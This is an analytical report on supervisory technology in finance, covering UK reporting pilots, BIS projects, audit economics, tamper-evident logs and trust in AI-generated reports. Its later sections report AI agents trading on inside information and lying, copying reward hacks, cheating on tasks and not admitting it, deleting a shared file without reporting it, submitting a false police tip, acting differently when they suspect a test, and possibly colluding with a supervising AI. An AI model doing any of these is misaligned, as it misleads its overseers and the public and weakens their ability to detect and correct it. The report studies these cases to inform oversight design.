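A large lender spent about £1.14 million a year on mortgage reporting, excluding technology. Much of this went on working out what the rules meant, preparing reports and answering queries. The team estimated that DRR would reduce the cost to £760,000. It assumed that a new central body would maintain the shared standards and run the software, which would cost £5.31 million to set up and £3.03 million a year to run. The lender's share of the running cost, £361,000 a year, would use up nearly all of its saving, so its total cost would fall by only 2%.

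The result depended heavily on how firms adopted the system:

| How a large lender adopts DRR | Year it recovers its costs | Net position after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| For mortgages only | Not within ten years | −£457,000 |
| For mortgages, reusing existing standards | 3 | +£3.6 million |
| For mortgages, shortly before a reporting change that would otherwise cost £3 million | 4 | +£661,000 |
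| For mortgages and two more areas of reporting | 7 | +£8.7 million |

Reusing standards saves one lender about £4 million because the central body has less to build. This is a good reason to add supervisory messages to an existing protocol such as A2A.

The £8.7 million figure deserves less weight. The team had not chosen the two extra areas and says it assumed their costs and benefits would resemble those of mortgages. Yet in its model, the two areas eventually save the lender £988,000 and £1.24 million a year, compared with £99,000 for mortgages. The team also left out the regulators' own costs because it thought they would vary too much with the final design, so the model cannot show whether the country as a whole would save money.

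Ten UK mortgage reports contained 860 separate data definitions between them. In the most encouraging result, the team built a model within six weeks that could describe all ten reports with 160. No firm had used the model for live reporting, and the team had not yet validated it. But a lender has much less room for error when matching its records to 160 definitions than to 860.

### Why the UK changed course

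The FCA and the Bank of England asked PA Consulting to review the programme. The consultancy advised them to work next on a data dictionary that precisely defines the terms in the rulebook, and to keep watching the tools for writing rules as code before committing to one. According to the FCA, the consultants also wanted firms to keep generating their own reports, using open standards, and wanted the regulators to make a case for DRR that went beyond cost savings.

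In the first half of 2020 the FCA and the Bank of England began working separately, citing different mandates and priorities, though they said they still broadly agreed on goals and methods. The FCA moved to a third phase, which its *Digital regulatory reporting* describes as laying the foundations for rules as code, mainly by getting everyone to interpret definitions the same way. The Bank reviewed its data collection. Its *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2* also promised a joint review of the legal implications of writing reporting instructions as code, since a firm would need to know which version counted if the code and the English text disagreed.

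Much of this work continued in a joint programme called Transforming Data Collection, which was meant to bring improvements over a decade. A-Team Insight's *UK FCA Targets up to £4 billion of Reporting Costs* quotes Rathi as citing 20,000 rules across 58,000 firms and reporting costs of £1.5 billion to £4 billion a year. The Bank of England later said the FCA would pilot a way of retiring data collections that regulators no longer need, a much simpler step than machine-executable rules.

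So the UK started with automation and then went back to definitions, which a live link between two AIs would need as well.

### Joining bank returns to live news

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, runs an Innovation Hub that builds prototypes with them. In January 2021 the Hub's Singapore centre and MAS started Project Ellipse, which used AI for supervision. BIS's *Project Ellipse* (2022) explains that supervisors received banks' figures every month or quarter and, between returns, searched the news by hand for signs of trouble.

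The prototype took in a live news feed. Its AI picked out passages suggesting that a company might become insolvent, worked out which company they referred to, and looked for banks that had lent to it. The supervisor then saw an alert on a dashboard, with an estimate of the effect on each bank's capital. To estimate a bank's loss if the company failed, the prototype used this formula:

loss = share of the loan lost × amount owed − collateral

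A negative result counted as zero. Suppose a bank has lent a retailer £400 million, holds £100 million of collateral and would lose 60% of the loan if the retailer failed. The formula gives a loss of £140 million (60% of £400 million, minus the collateral). If the bank has £5 billion of core capital and £40 billion of risk-weighted assets, its capital ratio would fall from 12.5% to 12.15%, still well above the minimum. The supervisor could then check whether other banks had lent to the retailer or to similar companies, and whether forced sales would spread the losses.

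The news was live, but a supervisor using existing returns could have loan figures three months old. If the bank had halved its loan in the meantime and kept the same collateral, the loss would be only £20 million. A fast alert can therefore contain a badly outdated estimate, and the supervisor would still have to phone the bank.

The Project Ellipse prototype used real news and real companies but invented bank exposures. BIS's findings describe what the platform could do but don't include how many problems it caught or how many of its alerts were false. The platform could not send instructions to banks. MAS was adapting the prototype for its own use in 2022, and BIS's *Project Ellipse* page now lists the project as concluded.

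### Finding crime in payment data

Project Hertha, which BIS's London centre ran with the Bank of England, is the best source of measured results. Criminals often move money through accounts at several banks, and each bank sees only its own customers. A payment system operator sees payments between all the banks but knows much less about the people making them. The project's final report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* (June 2025), measured how much financial crime the banks and the operator could find separately and together.

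The team simulated a year of UK retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and eight banks. It hid 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types in the data. The operator's model received only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. Each bank's model had all the data that bank would hold on its own customers. Every model could flag the riskiest 1% of accounts.

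Banks alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and the operator alone found 39%. When the banks' models also received the operator's risk scores, and learned from past cases when to rely on them, they found 49%, which BIS reports as a 12% improvement. For types of scheme that were not in the training data, the share that banks found rose from 33% to 41%, a 26% improvement.

The 12% improvement means catching about 50 more illicit accounts for every 100,000 accounts. The team made about 1% of accounts illicit, so 100,000 accounts would include about 1,000 illicit ones, and the models would flag 1,000 accounts in total. Banks alone would catch about 440 illicit accounts and wrongly flag 560 honest customers. With the operator's scores, they would catch about 490 and wrongly flag 510. The gain is worthwhile, and BIS itself calls it material but small.

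An earlier BIS project, Aurora, had larger gains. According to BIS, it detected up to three times as much laundering in complex schemes and cut false alarms by up to 80%. But BIS compared Aurora with banks that work separately and use fixed rules, while the banks in Hertha already had machine learning. Much of Aurora's gain may have come from replacing the fixed rules, which a bank could do without sharing any data.

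Hertha is also the closest of these projects to a working exchange between two AIs. The operator's model sends a score to the bank's model, the bank investigates, and the bank reports the outcome so that the operator can retrain its model. However, the operator does not act as a supervisor, since it asks no questions and cannot freeze an account. The banks decide what to do, and the regulator only makes sure that they use adequate tools.

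Using the operator's data, models trained on confirmed past cases found 39% of illicit accounts, while models that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%. A regulator monitoring AI agents in the same way would probably start with a weak detector, because there are few confirmed cases of a payment agent going wrong, whereas banks have decades of laundering cases to learn from. Regulators could improve the detector by requiring firms to report agent failures in a common format.

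Flags were also less reliable when the operator flagged more accounts. Only 5% were wrong when it flagged the 500 riskiest accounts, but 73% were wrong when it flagged enough to catch 51% of the illicit ones. A bank could reasonably pause payments based on the shorter list, but doing so with the longer list would mostly inconvenience honest people.

### Putting the rules into the payment

Project Mandala dealt with compliance checks on money crossing borders. BIS ran it with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. The payments news site PYMNTS, in *BIS*, lists the project's components as a messaging system between the participants, a rules engine and a proof engine. The rules engine checks a transaction against each country's requirements, such as sanctions lists and limits on capital flows. The proof engine produces evidence of the checks.

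The team tried this on a loan between Singapore and Malaysia and on an investment in unlisted securities between South Korea and Australia, according to CryptoRank. In the loan case, central banks could monitor compliance in real time.

Mandala comes closer to constraining firms than DRR did, because the check is part of the transaction and doesn't wait for a regulatory return. But the constraint comes from rules that people wrote beforehand, not from a central bank's AI deciding whether to block a loan. BIS's *Project Mandala* (2024) keeps financial institutions responsible for interpreting and applying those rules. Mandala resembles SAFR's checkpoint, extended to cross-border transactions. It completed its proof of concept in October 2024, and BIS presents it as a demonstration, not a live service. In a March 2025 speech, *Working together to ensure financial integrity*, BIS suggested combining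 components from several of its projects into a set of tools against financial crime.

### What authorities use now

The oldest large deployments, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's market surveillance, only observe. The newer AI tools seem to work much the same way but automate more of the analysis.

*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 4 December 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications. The article covers the National Futures Association, which polices US derivatives firms, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. Monitoring exposures can show that a firm has taken on too much risk, and monitoring communications can help explain why. Both kinds of monitoring work whether or not the firm uses an AI agent, but neither lets the regulator stop one.

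In October, Michael Selig, the chairman of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said his agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

The FCA's "first responder" agents would likewise work for its own staff. The FCA's 2026/27 trial of automated data-sharing is more relevant to a supervisory channel, because it could let the regulator get data without waiting for a firm to compile and send a return. But the trial takes place in a sandbox, and Digital Watch lists it beside measures such as dropping some reporting requirements. The FCA has presented the trial as a way to share data and has not suggested that its AI would question or limit a firm's agents.

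Regulators may not yet have much need for AI that oversees other AI in real time. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects most financial agents in the near term to work as supervised assistants or within tight limits. As long as a person at the bank still approves an agent's actions, a regulator can ask that person about them.

| Case | Who ran it | Data and speed | Who used AI | Power to constrain | Result |
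|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRR pilot, 2018 | FCA, Bank of England, six firms | Invented firm data, checked on demand | Nobody | None | Two rules ran as code |
| DRR pilot, 2019 | Same regulators, seven firms | Cost survey and test files | Nobody | None | Estimated 2% saving on mortgage reporting alone |
| Ellipse, 2021–22 | BIS, MAS | Live news, invented bank exposures | Supervisor | None | Working prototype, no detection figures |
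| Mandala, 2024 | BIS, four central banks | Cross-border deals, monitored in real time | Nobody (coded rules) | Pre-set rules, which firms apply | Two test cases completed |
| Hertha, 2025 | BIS, Bank of England | A year of simulated payments | Payment operator and banks | None, banks decide | 12% more illicit accounts found |
| FCA market agents, 2026 | FCA | A billion rows of market data a day | Supervisor | None announced | No figures published |
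| FCA data-sharing trial, 2026/27 | FCA | Automated sharing in a sandbox | Not stated | None announced | No figures published |
| Market monitoring, 2026 | National Futures Association, ESMA | Exposures and communications | Supervisor | None reported | No figures reported |

### Detection, speed and harm

These projects tested different things, so together they don't show that supervisory AI works in general. A tool can find more problems, alert the supervisor to them sooner, or reduce the damage they cause, and success at one does not guarantee the others.

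The evidence is strongest for detection. Hertha compared banks with and without the operator's scores on the same simulated payments, so its 12% figure is a fair measure of what the scores added. The main uncertainty is whether real criminals behave like simulated ones. The team designed the schemes with experts' help and left out business accounts, which launderers also use.

The evidence mostly shows that faster reporting is technically possible. A regulator in the first DRR pilot could run a mortgage check on any day of the quarter, and Ellipse could raise an alert soon after a news story appeared. These results do not include how many days sooner a supervisor learned of a real problem. The DRR savings are in pounds and come from firms doing less work, which is useful but would not by itself protect a customer.

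None of the results measures a reduction in harm, which could be much smaller than the improvement in detection. To illustrate this with Hertha's detection rates, suppose 100 illicit accounts each receive £10,000 of stolen money. Banks detect 44 of the accounts on their own and 49 with the operator's scores. Suppose also that criminals move the money so quickly that banks freeze it in time in only one in five detected cases. Banks then save £88,000 without the scores and £98,000 with them. Detection improves by 12%, but victims' losses fall by only about 1%, from £912,000 to £902,000.

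In this example, doubling the share of cases in which the bank acts in time would save another £98,000, nearly ten times as much as the better detection did. The real proportions may be quite different. BIS cites an estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that countries recover less than 2% of illicit money, which suggests plenty of room for improvement after detection as well as before it.

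A payment operator could measure harm directly in a six-month trial by giving its scores to half of a group of banks and comparing how much stolen money each half stopped. Criminals might move their accounts to the banks without scores, which would make the scores look better than they are. The trial would still provide better evidence about harm than another test on simulated data.

### What holds supervisors back

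Supervisors cite data problems first when explaining slow progress. BIS's Ellipse team found that banks often draw figures from old, unconnected systems, so a single bank may describe the same product in several ways. The DRR team likewise called the lack of standard definitions a significant barrier to new analytical techniques. The supervisor's AI could guess which records match, but each wrong guess would produce a false alert or hide a real one.

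In 2022, BIS wrote that a large majority of authorities were still using early generations of technology, which mostly help them describe what has happened and why. They collected data through fixed templates, so a supervisor who wanted a new figure quickly had to design a new template and wait for firms to fill it in. A regulator with such a data system would have to replace much of it before it could use a live feed from firms' agents.

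Buying a finished product is also difficult. When the DRR team searched the market in 2019, it found nothing that met all its requirements. Some products relied on a vendor's private standards, which would have tied regulators and thousands of firms to that vendor. Some open alternatives had few tools or experienced users. Austria's banks and central bank built a shared reporting utility, but the DRR team noted that using a single vendor can create the same dependence. Derivatives were easier than mortgages because the industry already had a widely used open standard. A regulator could sensibly start a supervisory channel in an area that has such a standard.

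Staff shortages hinder the development of these tools and increase the need for them. The first DRR pilot left promising methods untested because it lacked people. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the FCA now expects to take on anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, such as law and accountancy firms, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it regulates. The transfer should start in late 2028 and run through 2030, according to EconoTimes. The FCA will need software to decide which of these businesses to look at first, and that may well take priority over connecting to the agents of a few advanced banks.

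Even a good tool has to fit into the way an authority works. Supervisors quoted in Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) must choose between moving quickly and first building strong data and governance structures. The heads of ESMA and the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority discussed obstacles to their AI plans at an ESMA event in Paris, according to Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*.

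The Ellipse team raised a more awkward problem that better software would not solve. Some people may object that spotting emerging risks is the bank's job and that supervisors should not take it over. An authority with a live dashboard would also find it harder to explain why it had done nothing. If an alert about the retailer appeared on Monday and the bank that lent to it failed on Friday, the public would want to know what the supervisor had done in between.

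## Whether the regulator can trust what a firm's AI reports

A supervisor who acts quickly on an alert needs accurate figures, and most of the figures sent over a live link would come from the firm. Adversarial reporting is reporting by a party that gains from misleading the supervisor, through falsehood, omission or selective timing. A firm can also send wrong figures in good faith because it doesn't know what its AI agent did.

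### Four ways a report can mislead

Take the lender whose agent refers vulnerable customers to trained staff. Referrals were 11% of cases until a software update four months ago, and have been 4% since. Its next report to the FCA could mislead in any of these ways:

| Failure | What the lender reports | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| False report | Referrals are 11% | The lender's own records show 4% |
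| Omission | The agent has had a software update | The report leaves out the fall in referrals |
| Misleading timing or framing | Referrals averaged 9% over the past year | This is true, but they have been 4% for four months |
| Honest ignorance | Referrals are 11% | The lender's system counts cases that the agent referred and then closed before staff saw them |

The FCA could catch the false report by reading the lender's records. It could prevent much of the misleading framing by fixing the reporting period and asking for monthly figures. Omissions are harder to catch because everything in the report is correct, so the FCA has to know what else should be there. Honest ignorance is harder still, since the lender's records contain the same mistake as its report.

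An agent can also mislead its own firm. In their Systemic Risk Centre article, Danielsson and Uthemann cite experiments by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model instructed to obey securities law traded on inside information and then lied about it. A bank that passed on that agent's account would unknowingly give the regulator false information.

### The inspection model

A simple economic model shows when a firm that cares only about money would report truthfully. Let g be what the firm gains by misreporting, a the chance that the regulator audits the report, d the chance that an audit detects a false one, and F the penalty. The expected penalty is a × d × F, so honesty pays when:

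a × d × F ≥ g

Suppose the lender would save £2 million by reporting 11% and leaving the agent as it is. The penalty is £20 million, and an audit detects a false report half the time. The expected penalty, a × 0.5 × £20 million, must then be at least £2 million, so a must be at least 0.2, meaning the FCA has to audit at least one report in five.

Auditing a fifth of reports takes a lot of staff. If 1,000 firms report every month, that means 2,400 audits a year. At two days per audit, the work would occupy about 22 officials full time. An AI system could read all 12,000 reports at little extra cost, which would raise a, the share of reports audited, to 1. But d, the chance that an audit finds what is wrong with a report, could easily be much lower for the AI than for an official who visits the lender and opens case files.

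| Chance that an audit detects a false report (d) | Share of reports the FCA must audit (a) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 5% | Even auditing every report is not enough |

If the AI reads everything but detects only 8% of false reports, the expected penalty is £1.6 million and the lender still gains by misreporting. Having officials audit a fifth of the reports instead raises the expected penalty to £2 million. Using both raises the chance of detection to 17.2% and the expected penalty to £3.44 million, provided that the AI and the officials don't tend to miss the same false reports. The officials should choose at least some of their audits at random, or they will look only where the AI has already flagged a problem.

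The FCA could try to raise d by making the AI quicker to flag reports as false, but then it would accuse more honest firms. If an audit wrongly penalises an honest firm with probability e, firms gain less from being honest, and the condition becomes a × (d − e) × F ≥ g. If e is 0.1, the FCA would have to audit a quarter of reports instead of a fifth. A full investigation should clear most honest firms before any fine, though they would still lose time and pay legal fees.

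A larger penalty can make up for weak detection only if the firm can pay it. A small lender that would go bankrupt at £5 million has no reason to fear a £20 million fine more than a £5 million one. For that lender, the FCA would have to audit 80% of reports.

Few regulators are likely to know their own d, the share of false reports they detect, but they can estimate it by planting errors, as the FCA could do to check staff who approve AI drafts. If a regulator's AI finds 90 of 200 false reports planted in a test copy of the data, d is about 45%, give or take seven percentage points. The test covers only the kinds of error that the testers thought of, so the true figure is probably lower.

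### Whether penalties affect an AI

Danielsson and Uthemann's objection that penalties mean nothing to an algorithm seems to undermine this model. An agent has no money to lose, and even disapproval that it can read may not deter it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Nearly every agent that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" copied it, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

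These results suggest that telling a bank's agent that the regulator has punished some conduct may do little to prevent that conduct, and could even spread it. But the "rejected" label carried no penalty for the agents, so it resembles a reprimand more than a fine.

A fine can still change what a bank does, because the bank chooses the model, writes its instructions, decides how closely to monitor it and can take it out of service. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves write that banks must control their AI. The bank can't pass the blame to its supplier either, at least in the EU. Ren and colleagues note that ESMA's briefing on algorithmic trading keeps firms fully responsible for algorithms they get from third parties.

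Suppose the lender's agent writes its reports to the FCA, and each report has a 30% chance of containing a serious falsehood the lender doesn't know about. Better monitoring would cut that chance to 5% and cost £300,000. If the FCA audits a fifth of reports, the expected penalty for a false one is £2 million. Cutting the chance of a false report by 25 percentage points then saves the lender an expected £500,000, so monitoring is worth buying. If the FCA audited only a tenth, the expected saving would be £250,000, and the lender wouldn't buy it. More frequent audits can therefore make the agent's reports more accurate even if the fine doesn't deter the agent itself, because they give the lender a reason to monitor it.

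This works only if the FCA also fines mistakes that the lender didn't know about. If it fined only deliberate lies, the lender could avoid the fine by not looking for mistakes, which is the incentive that Reed and colleagues worry about. But if it fined every mistake equally, a lender that found an old error might keep quiet and hope that nobody else noticed. The FCA could therefore set lower fines for errors that firms promptly disclose. If silence has an expected cost of £2 million, a £500,000 fine makes disclosure cheaper while leaving some reason to prevent the error.

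Danielsson and Uthemann also worry that investigators may be unable to tell whether the bank, an executive, the vendor or the model's developer caused the harm. Enforcement might then punish the wrong party or encourage firms to keep their systems opaque. Making the bank responsible settles who pays, but firms still benefit from opacity because a system that nobody can reconstruct lowers d.

The bank could also add its own penalties when training its agent, as researchers did with the AI traders that had learned to spoof. But this penalises only what a detector catches, so its success depends on how good the detector is.

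### What a tamper-evident log proves

SAFR and similar frameworks rely on tamper-evident logs, which let a reader detect later changes. In a common design, each log entry contains a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different code.

Suppose entry 501 in the bank's log records a payment of £4,900. If someone later changes it to £490, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 502. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite entry 502 and every entry after it. If the bank sends the latest hash to the regulator every hour, the regulator could detect even a complete rewrite, because the final hash would differ from the regulator's copy.

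So the log proves that entry 501 hasn't changed since the bank sent the next hash. It doesn't prove that the agent paid £4,900, just as a signature doesn't prove that a message is true. The log may also be incomplete. A missing entry number would reveal a deletion, but an agent that never connected to the log would leave no gap in the numbering.

Even a true and complete log may not answer the regulator's question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers yes-or-no findings about specific events, such as whether confidential data left a firm or whether a person could have intervened. Janssen argues that a record can support such a finding only if it contains two things:

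- **A legal type for each event.** An entry that reads "file sent" doesn't show whether the file held protected data or whether the recipient was outside the firm.
- **The relation that matters.** To decide whether a person could have stopped a payment, the regulator has to know who had the authority to stop it and how long they had. The time of the payment isn't enough.

Janssen's main example is a firm with two agents. One can read confidential documents about a planned takeover, and the other can send messages to the trading desk. The log records that the first agent read a document and the second sent a message, both with permission. The firm has broken the law only if information from the document reached the message. A list of actions can't show that, so the log also has to link the message to its sources.

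Such links can still miss things, such as when a summary loses track of where its facts came from or an employee reads something on one screen and types it into another. Janssen also says that a well-structured record can be incomplete, wrongly labelled or dishonest, and that the criterion provides "legibility, not truthfulness".

The criterion follows fairly directly from its definitions, but its practical value is less certain. The paper has no results yet, but Janssen plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different records: plain logs, logs with links between events, and logs with both links and legal types. If the panel with plain logs does as well as the panel with the fullest records, the criterion is wrong or trivial.

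Some evidence suggests that full records are hard to use. On a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems described by Ren and colleagues, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. A regulator with the same success rate would often know which of a bank's agents had gone wrong without knowing which step caused the failure.

### Checking reports against other people's records

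Auditors have long preferred evidence from outside the firm they are auditing. Ren and colleagues apply the same principle to trading agents, ranking evidence from weakest to strongest:

1. the agent's own reasons and stated confidence
2. the firm's internal records, such as order logs
3. running the decision again or testing the agent under stress
4. inspecting the model itself
5. confirmation from an exchange, a broker or a public blockchain

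Ren and colleagues invent an Nvidia trade in which the agent reports 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800, because the last order was only partly filled. Nobody lied, but only the broker's statement reveals the mistake. They conclude that nobody should approve any stage of an agent's work on the agent's word alone.

The natural way to check a firm's reported trades is to compare them with the other party's records. EU rules already require both sides to report many derivatives trades. Suppose a bank's counterparties list 10,000 trades with it on one day. The regulator's software compares them with the bank's report by trade number, amount, price and time. It finds that 9,960 match, 25 differ in some detail and 15 are missing from the bank's report. The 25 differences may well come from rounding errors or wrongly set clocks. The regulator should investigate the 15 missing trades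 first, because it could not have found them from the bank's log alone.

This kind of check can greatly improve detection. If it raised d from 50% to 95% for trades, the regulator in the inspection model would need to audit only about one report in ten, though software could match every trade.

Two records aren't always independent. When a bank sends a payment, it describes the purpose, and the payment operator may copy that description. The operator's record is then good evidence of the amount and time but no further evidence of the purpose. Two banks that buy their reporting software from the same vendor could also make the same mistake.

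For many of the facts a supervisor wants, such as why the lender's agent closed a case, no other party can confirm the report. The regulator could rerun the decision on the same inputs, but Ren and colleagues point out that agents don't reliably repeat themselves. One different result therefore proves little. If the agent made the reported decision in only one of 50 reruns, the regulator would have better grounds for doubting the report.

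The other party also has to notice what is in its records. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had gained access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If a regulator had asked them whether anything unusual had happened, they would have said no.

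### How often AI agents cheat

The inspection model assumes that someone gains from misreporting. An AI agent has no money of its own, but its training may lead it to finish tasks in ways its user would reject. Test results for this behavior vary widely between AI models.

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

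In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A supervisor who relied on the agent's reports would not have learned about the deletion.

A bank can therefore reduce the risk considerably by choosing its model well, which is another reason to think that fines on the bank could help. The test uses everyday tasks, so the figures don't show how often an agent would mislead a regulator. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, treats cheating on such tasks as a sign of worse trouble at higher stakes. That is plausible, but the rates don't measure it.

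The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks with set limits and ran each model 475 times. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 14.1% of its runs. CyberScoop reports that fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models were no more or less likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that the way developers train the models caused the cheating.

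For a supervisor, this is a reason to be wary of the easiest kind of audit, in which the regulator's AI simply asks agents whether they have broken a rule. It could ask every agent every minute, which would make *a* as high as possible, but *d* would be low if most agents that had broken a rule wouldn't admit it.

AI agents have behaved similarly outside formal tests of cheating. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone or concealed what it had done. The catalogue includes only incidents that people noticed and documented, so it doesn't show how common such incidents are.

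### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) contains a good example of honest ignorance. On 18 July 2026, during a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed tasks on random web pages, the model submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

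Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

| Date | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its own test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

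The date of discovery comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had the tip in their records throughout, but their website had marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Detection took eight times as long as reporting. A live link between Anthropic and the police would have removed at most nine of the 81 days, because Anthropic had nothing to send before 28 September. If the police had asked in August whether Anthropic's AI had sent them a false tip, Anthropic could honestly have answered that it knew of none, even though the evidence was already in its log. A log entry that recorded only "form submitted" would also fail Janssen's test, since it wouldn't show that the form was a statement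 to the police.

This tip did no serious harm, and Anthropic says all the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. The company disclosed the cases publicly and notified the agencies involved, but a firm with more to lose might have been slower to do so.

Anthropic's search for more serious incidents shows that automated audits can fail even when a firm wants to find the truth. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first used AI agents to find the tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. But the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR.

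The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence about d. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first search failed because Anthropic's list of what to scan was incomplete, so reading each transcript more carefully wouldn't have helped. Anthropic discovered the gap only when it had to assemble records for an outsider. This modestly supports requiring firms to hand over records regularly, even if the regulator reads only some of them.

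### When an agent suspects a test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a leading model often considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic had already met this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip. The model showed many signs of recognising one set of extreme scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent how it would behave in real situations (Anthropic's documentation, quoted in Willison, 2025).

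A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and if it does, the regulator will get misleading results. Questions sent over a supervisory channel are especially easy to recognise as tests, because the protocol requires the authority to identify itself. Suppose the invoice agent breaks its rules in 10% of difficult cases in ordinary work but in only 1% when it thinks someone is testing it. The regulator sends 500 difficult cases over the link and sees about five failures instead of 50. Sending 5,000 cases would give a more precise estimate of the 1% rate but would not reveal the 10% rate.

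The regulator could instead use test cases that arrive through ordinary channels, much as some regulators send mystery shoppers to banks. It could agree with the bank's senior staff beforehand to send realistic invoices from a test supplier. An agent might still suspect that some of these are tests, but it would have less evidence than a signed message from the FCA would give it. The regulator could also check the payment operator's records, which cover the agent's ordinary work and can be read without questioning the agent.

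An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Similarly, a bank's agent that mistook an urgent query for an exercise might describe what it would do in theory and leave out what it was actually doing. The authority could prevent this by marking every message as real or an exercise. Because the agent would then know which messages were exercises, the authority would have to use them mainly to test whether the link works, and judge the agent's conduct from its actual payments.

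## Whether the regulator's AI and the firm's AI could collude

The lender in the earlier example reported that its agent referred 11% of cases to trained staff, when the true figure was 4%. The FCA's AI might find the true figure in the lender's records and never tell anyone at the FCA. If the lender or its AI was involved in withholding it, this would be supervisory collusion, which means that the supervisor and the supervised jointly keep from the public authority something it would want to know. A lie by the lender alone doesn't count, because it deceives the FCA's AI as well.

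Economists also use "collusion" to describe rival firms keeping prices high together, which harms customers and does not require a supervisor. Regulatory capture is a wider term for an agency coming to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can happen openly, such as through lenient rules that anyone can read, whereas supervisory collusion requires a hidden fact.

The regulator's AI and the firm's AI can also miss the same violation without colluding, because they share a weakness. Either way, the regulator receives no report. Rewarding disclosure might break up collusion, but it wouldn't help with a shared weakness because neither system would have detected the violation.

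### Tirole's model of a supervisor who hides evidence

The standard model has three parties, which are an authority, a supervisor who watches on its behalf, and the party being supervised. Tirole (1985) gives the example of a factory in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper behind the model he published in 1986. An engineer checks a sample of a worker's pieces for faults, while the owner sees only that the pieces arrive. If nobody can secretly reward the engineer, a fixed salary is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. Once the worker can return a favour, the two do best if the engineer reports few faults and they share the gain. In this extreme case the reports are worthless, so the owner has no reason to hire an engineer.

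The favours are rarely cash. Workers can avoid striking to reward a foreman who protects them, and a defence contractor can hire an official it used to deal with. Even when the authority sees the favour, it can't easily prove there was a deal, because the contractor can say it hired the official for their talent.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied this to regulation. In their model, the US Congress relies on an agency to discover a firm's true costs. The agency sometimes finds proof that the costs are low, which it can hide but cannot forge. If it stays silent, the firm keeps money that Congress would otherwise have recovered. Congress can prevent a deal by paying the agency a reward R for disclosure, provided that:

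(1 + λ) × R ≥ S

Here S is what silence is worth to the firm, and λ is the extra cost of getting £1 of benefit to the agency. λ is above zero because a bribe risks prosecution and an expensive dinner is worth less to the guest than it costs the host.

If a bank would pay up to £5 million for the supervisor's silence, and must spend £1.25 for every £1 of benefit the supervisor receives, the supervisor can receive at most £4 million. The authority must therefore offer a reward of at least £4 million for reporting, or the bank can outbid it.

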